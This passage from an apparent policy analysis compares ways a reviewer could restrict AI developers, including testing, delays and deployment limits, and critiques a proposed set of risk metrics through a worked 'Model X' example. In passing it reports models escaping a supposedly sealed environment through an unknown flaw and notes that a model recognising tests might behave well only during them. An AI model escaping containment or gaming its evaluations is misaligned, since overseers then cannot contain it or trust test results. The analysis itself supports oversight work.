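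All three arrangements depend on courts holding developers responsible. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, but it remains unsettled whether the developer or the user should pay when a model causes harm (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### Restrictions in place of capital

Instead of requiring more capital, a reviewer could require more testing or restrict what the developer does with a model. It could require the developer to bring in independent testers and give them enough access to find serious flaws. It could also tighten access or security, for example by having the developer cut the model off from the open internet or reduce the number of employees who can use it. The reviewer could restrict a new model to vetted customers, or limit the developer's computing power, which would slow the training of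 the model's successor.

A compulsory delay would give the reviewer time to investigate further. A fixed wait for every developer, like the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline, resembles the minimum that Pillar 1 sets for all banks. The delay would work more like an add-on if reviewers could lengthen it for developers with weak evidence and shorten it for those with strong evidence.

| Substitute | Pays for damage | Makes risk costly to the developer | Can match the reviewer's concern |
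|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Tighter access or security | No | Moderately | Yes |
| Limits on deployment or computing power | No | Heavily | Yes, though computing power is a crude measure of danger |
| Compulsory delay | No | Heavily | Yes, day by day |
| Insurance | Up to the policy limit | Depends on the premium | Only if the insurer agrees or the reviewer can require more cover |
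| Catastrophe bonds | Up to the size of the fund | Slightly | Only through the index |
| Shared liability | Potentially a great deal | Only if courts are likely to enforce it | Only through the risk formula |

The restrictions don't compensate victims, but they can make a catastrophe less likely, which matters more than compensation when the damage could exceed what any company could pay. They also give the developer a strong reason to improve. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, each day that better evidence cuts from a delay is worth $10 million to the developer.

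Whether a reviewer can act without proving a violation depends on the law. Under the AI Act, a fine requires intent or negligence. In September 2026, American senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models, Ya Libnan reported (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the developer has to supply the proof, a reviewer can object to a weak safety case without showing that its conclusion is false.

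### Mehta's three measures

Reviewers of AI developers have no equivalent of risk-weighted assets from which to calculate an add-on. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to provide one for models that developers use internally, with three measures for setting how strict the controls should be.

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

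C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour is multiplied by a weight for the testers' independence and another for their access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary use from outside. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta describes what this score should cover but gives no formula.

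Mehta's example is "Model X", a research agent that about 400 employees use. It can also write to a system that feeds the company's products. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its estimated autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the strictest tier.

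The testing looks thorough until the weights are applied:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so it meets neither requirement. The developer must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, freeze the number of users and tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

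The proposal's best idea is to count uncertainty against the developer. The reviewer does not have to prove that Model X's autonomy is 0.85, and the developer can lower the figure by disclosing more. This is the closest the proposal comes to an add-on that a supervisor can impose on suspicion.

The numbers are much harder to defend. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and the thresholds illustrative, but the result depends on them. If the independence weight for the developer's own team were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass. At 0.3, the developer could pass by adding 1,374 hours of its own testing, less than a year's work for one employee. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but someone would have to judge what counts as a repeat.

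Multiplying the factors creates a more dangerous problem, because one low factor can hide two high ones. If Model X were sealed in a test environment with a reach of 0.01, its compute at risk would fall to about 2.6 × 10²⁴, even with autonomy at 0.85. That is a twentieth of the threshold, so the testing and robustness standards for the strictest tier would no longer apply. But according to CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a supposedly sealed environment and got out through a previously unknown flaw. Their measured reach would have been tiny until they escaped.

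Mehta anticipates part of this objection and sets a small minimum reach for highly capable models. But the minimum would have to be almost 0.2 to keep Model X in the strictest tier, which is not small. A better protection is Mehta's separate rule that a bad result on a dangerous-capability test can tighten controls regardless of the other scores.

A model's autonomy score also depends on the industry's most autonomous model. If a competitor released a model twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk would halve, although Model X had not changed. The robustness score could be misleading too, because developers could train models to do well on the standard tests, and a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them.

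Mehta considers gaming the proposal's most important structural weakness and borrows remedies from banking. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Similarly, developers would publish their own scores alongside scores from a standard table, and outsiders could audit the difference. This would limit self-serving estimates, but nobody has records for autonomy or reach comparable to the decades of loan losses that regulators can use to check bank risk weights.

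Mehta also concedes that critics could accuse the framework of importing "the appearance of rigour", and proposes pilots to test whether the measures work. Until those pilots are done, reviewers could treat the scores as a starting point for constrained judgement, as the ECB does with its own scores.

### A reviewer with a doubt and no proof

Suppose the imaginary developer submits a safety case on Monday for the model that completes 40% of its hacking tasks. The developer argues that its safeguards will stop criminals from using this ability. The reviewer suspects that the testers gave up too early, but has no successful attack to prove it. The model would earn $10 million a day. The costs below are rough assumptions.

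| Tool | What the reviewer could do on Tuesday | Cost if the safety case was sound |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Order 400 hours of independent testing | About $100,000 at $250 an hour |
| Tighter access or security | Cut the model off from the internet and most staff | Slower research and some lost sales |
| Limit on deployment | Allow only customers who bring in half the revenue | $70 million over two weeks |
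| Limit on computing power | Cap the next training run | A weaker or later successor, which is hard to price |
| Compulsory delay | Hold the release for two weeks | $140 million, plus the benefits customers would have had |
| Insurance | Order another $1 billion of cover, then wait for a quote | $50 million a year at a 5% premium |
| Catastrophe bond | Ask for a new safety rating | Perhaps $4 million a year |
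| Shared liability | Ask for a higher risk share | Nothing, unless another developer causes a catastrophe |

Testing is the only one of these measures that could settle the doubt, and it is cheap. But if the developer releases the model before testing is finished, criminals can look for the same flaw as the testers. The reviewer therefore needs to combine testing with a delay or a limited release. If testing would reliably find a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage, a two-week delay costing $140 million is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flaw is above 1.4%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but a reviewer could reasonably put it at 5%, which would justify the delay.

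A limited release to vetted customers would often be better, since it halves the cost and keeps the model from most potential attackers. It would not work if the developer plans to let anyone download the model. Nobody can recall the copies, so the reviewer has to act before the release.

Financial tools are of little immediate use to a reviewer who doubts a developer's safety case, though some could help pay for the damage if those doubts proved justified after the release. Requiring the developer to buy insurance would also give the insurer a reason to examine the safety case, but the examination probably wouldn't happen for months.

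Even a two-week delay would cost the developer many times what a one-point add-on costs the imaginary bank in a year. The developer would fight it hard, and a reviewer who expected this might approve a weak safety case. A power to act on suspicion could also be abused. Mehta warns that a government might use safety oversight to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies that fell out of political favour, and suggests court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Individual restrictions could expire too. The reviewer might be able to impose one for two weeks based on a reasoned doubt, but need new evidence from the tests to extend it.
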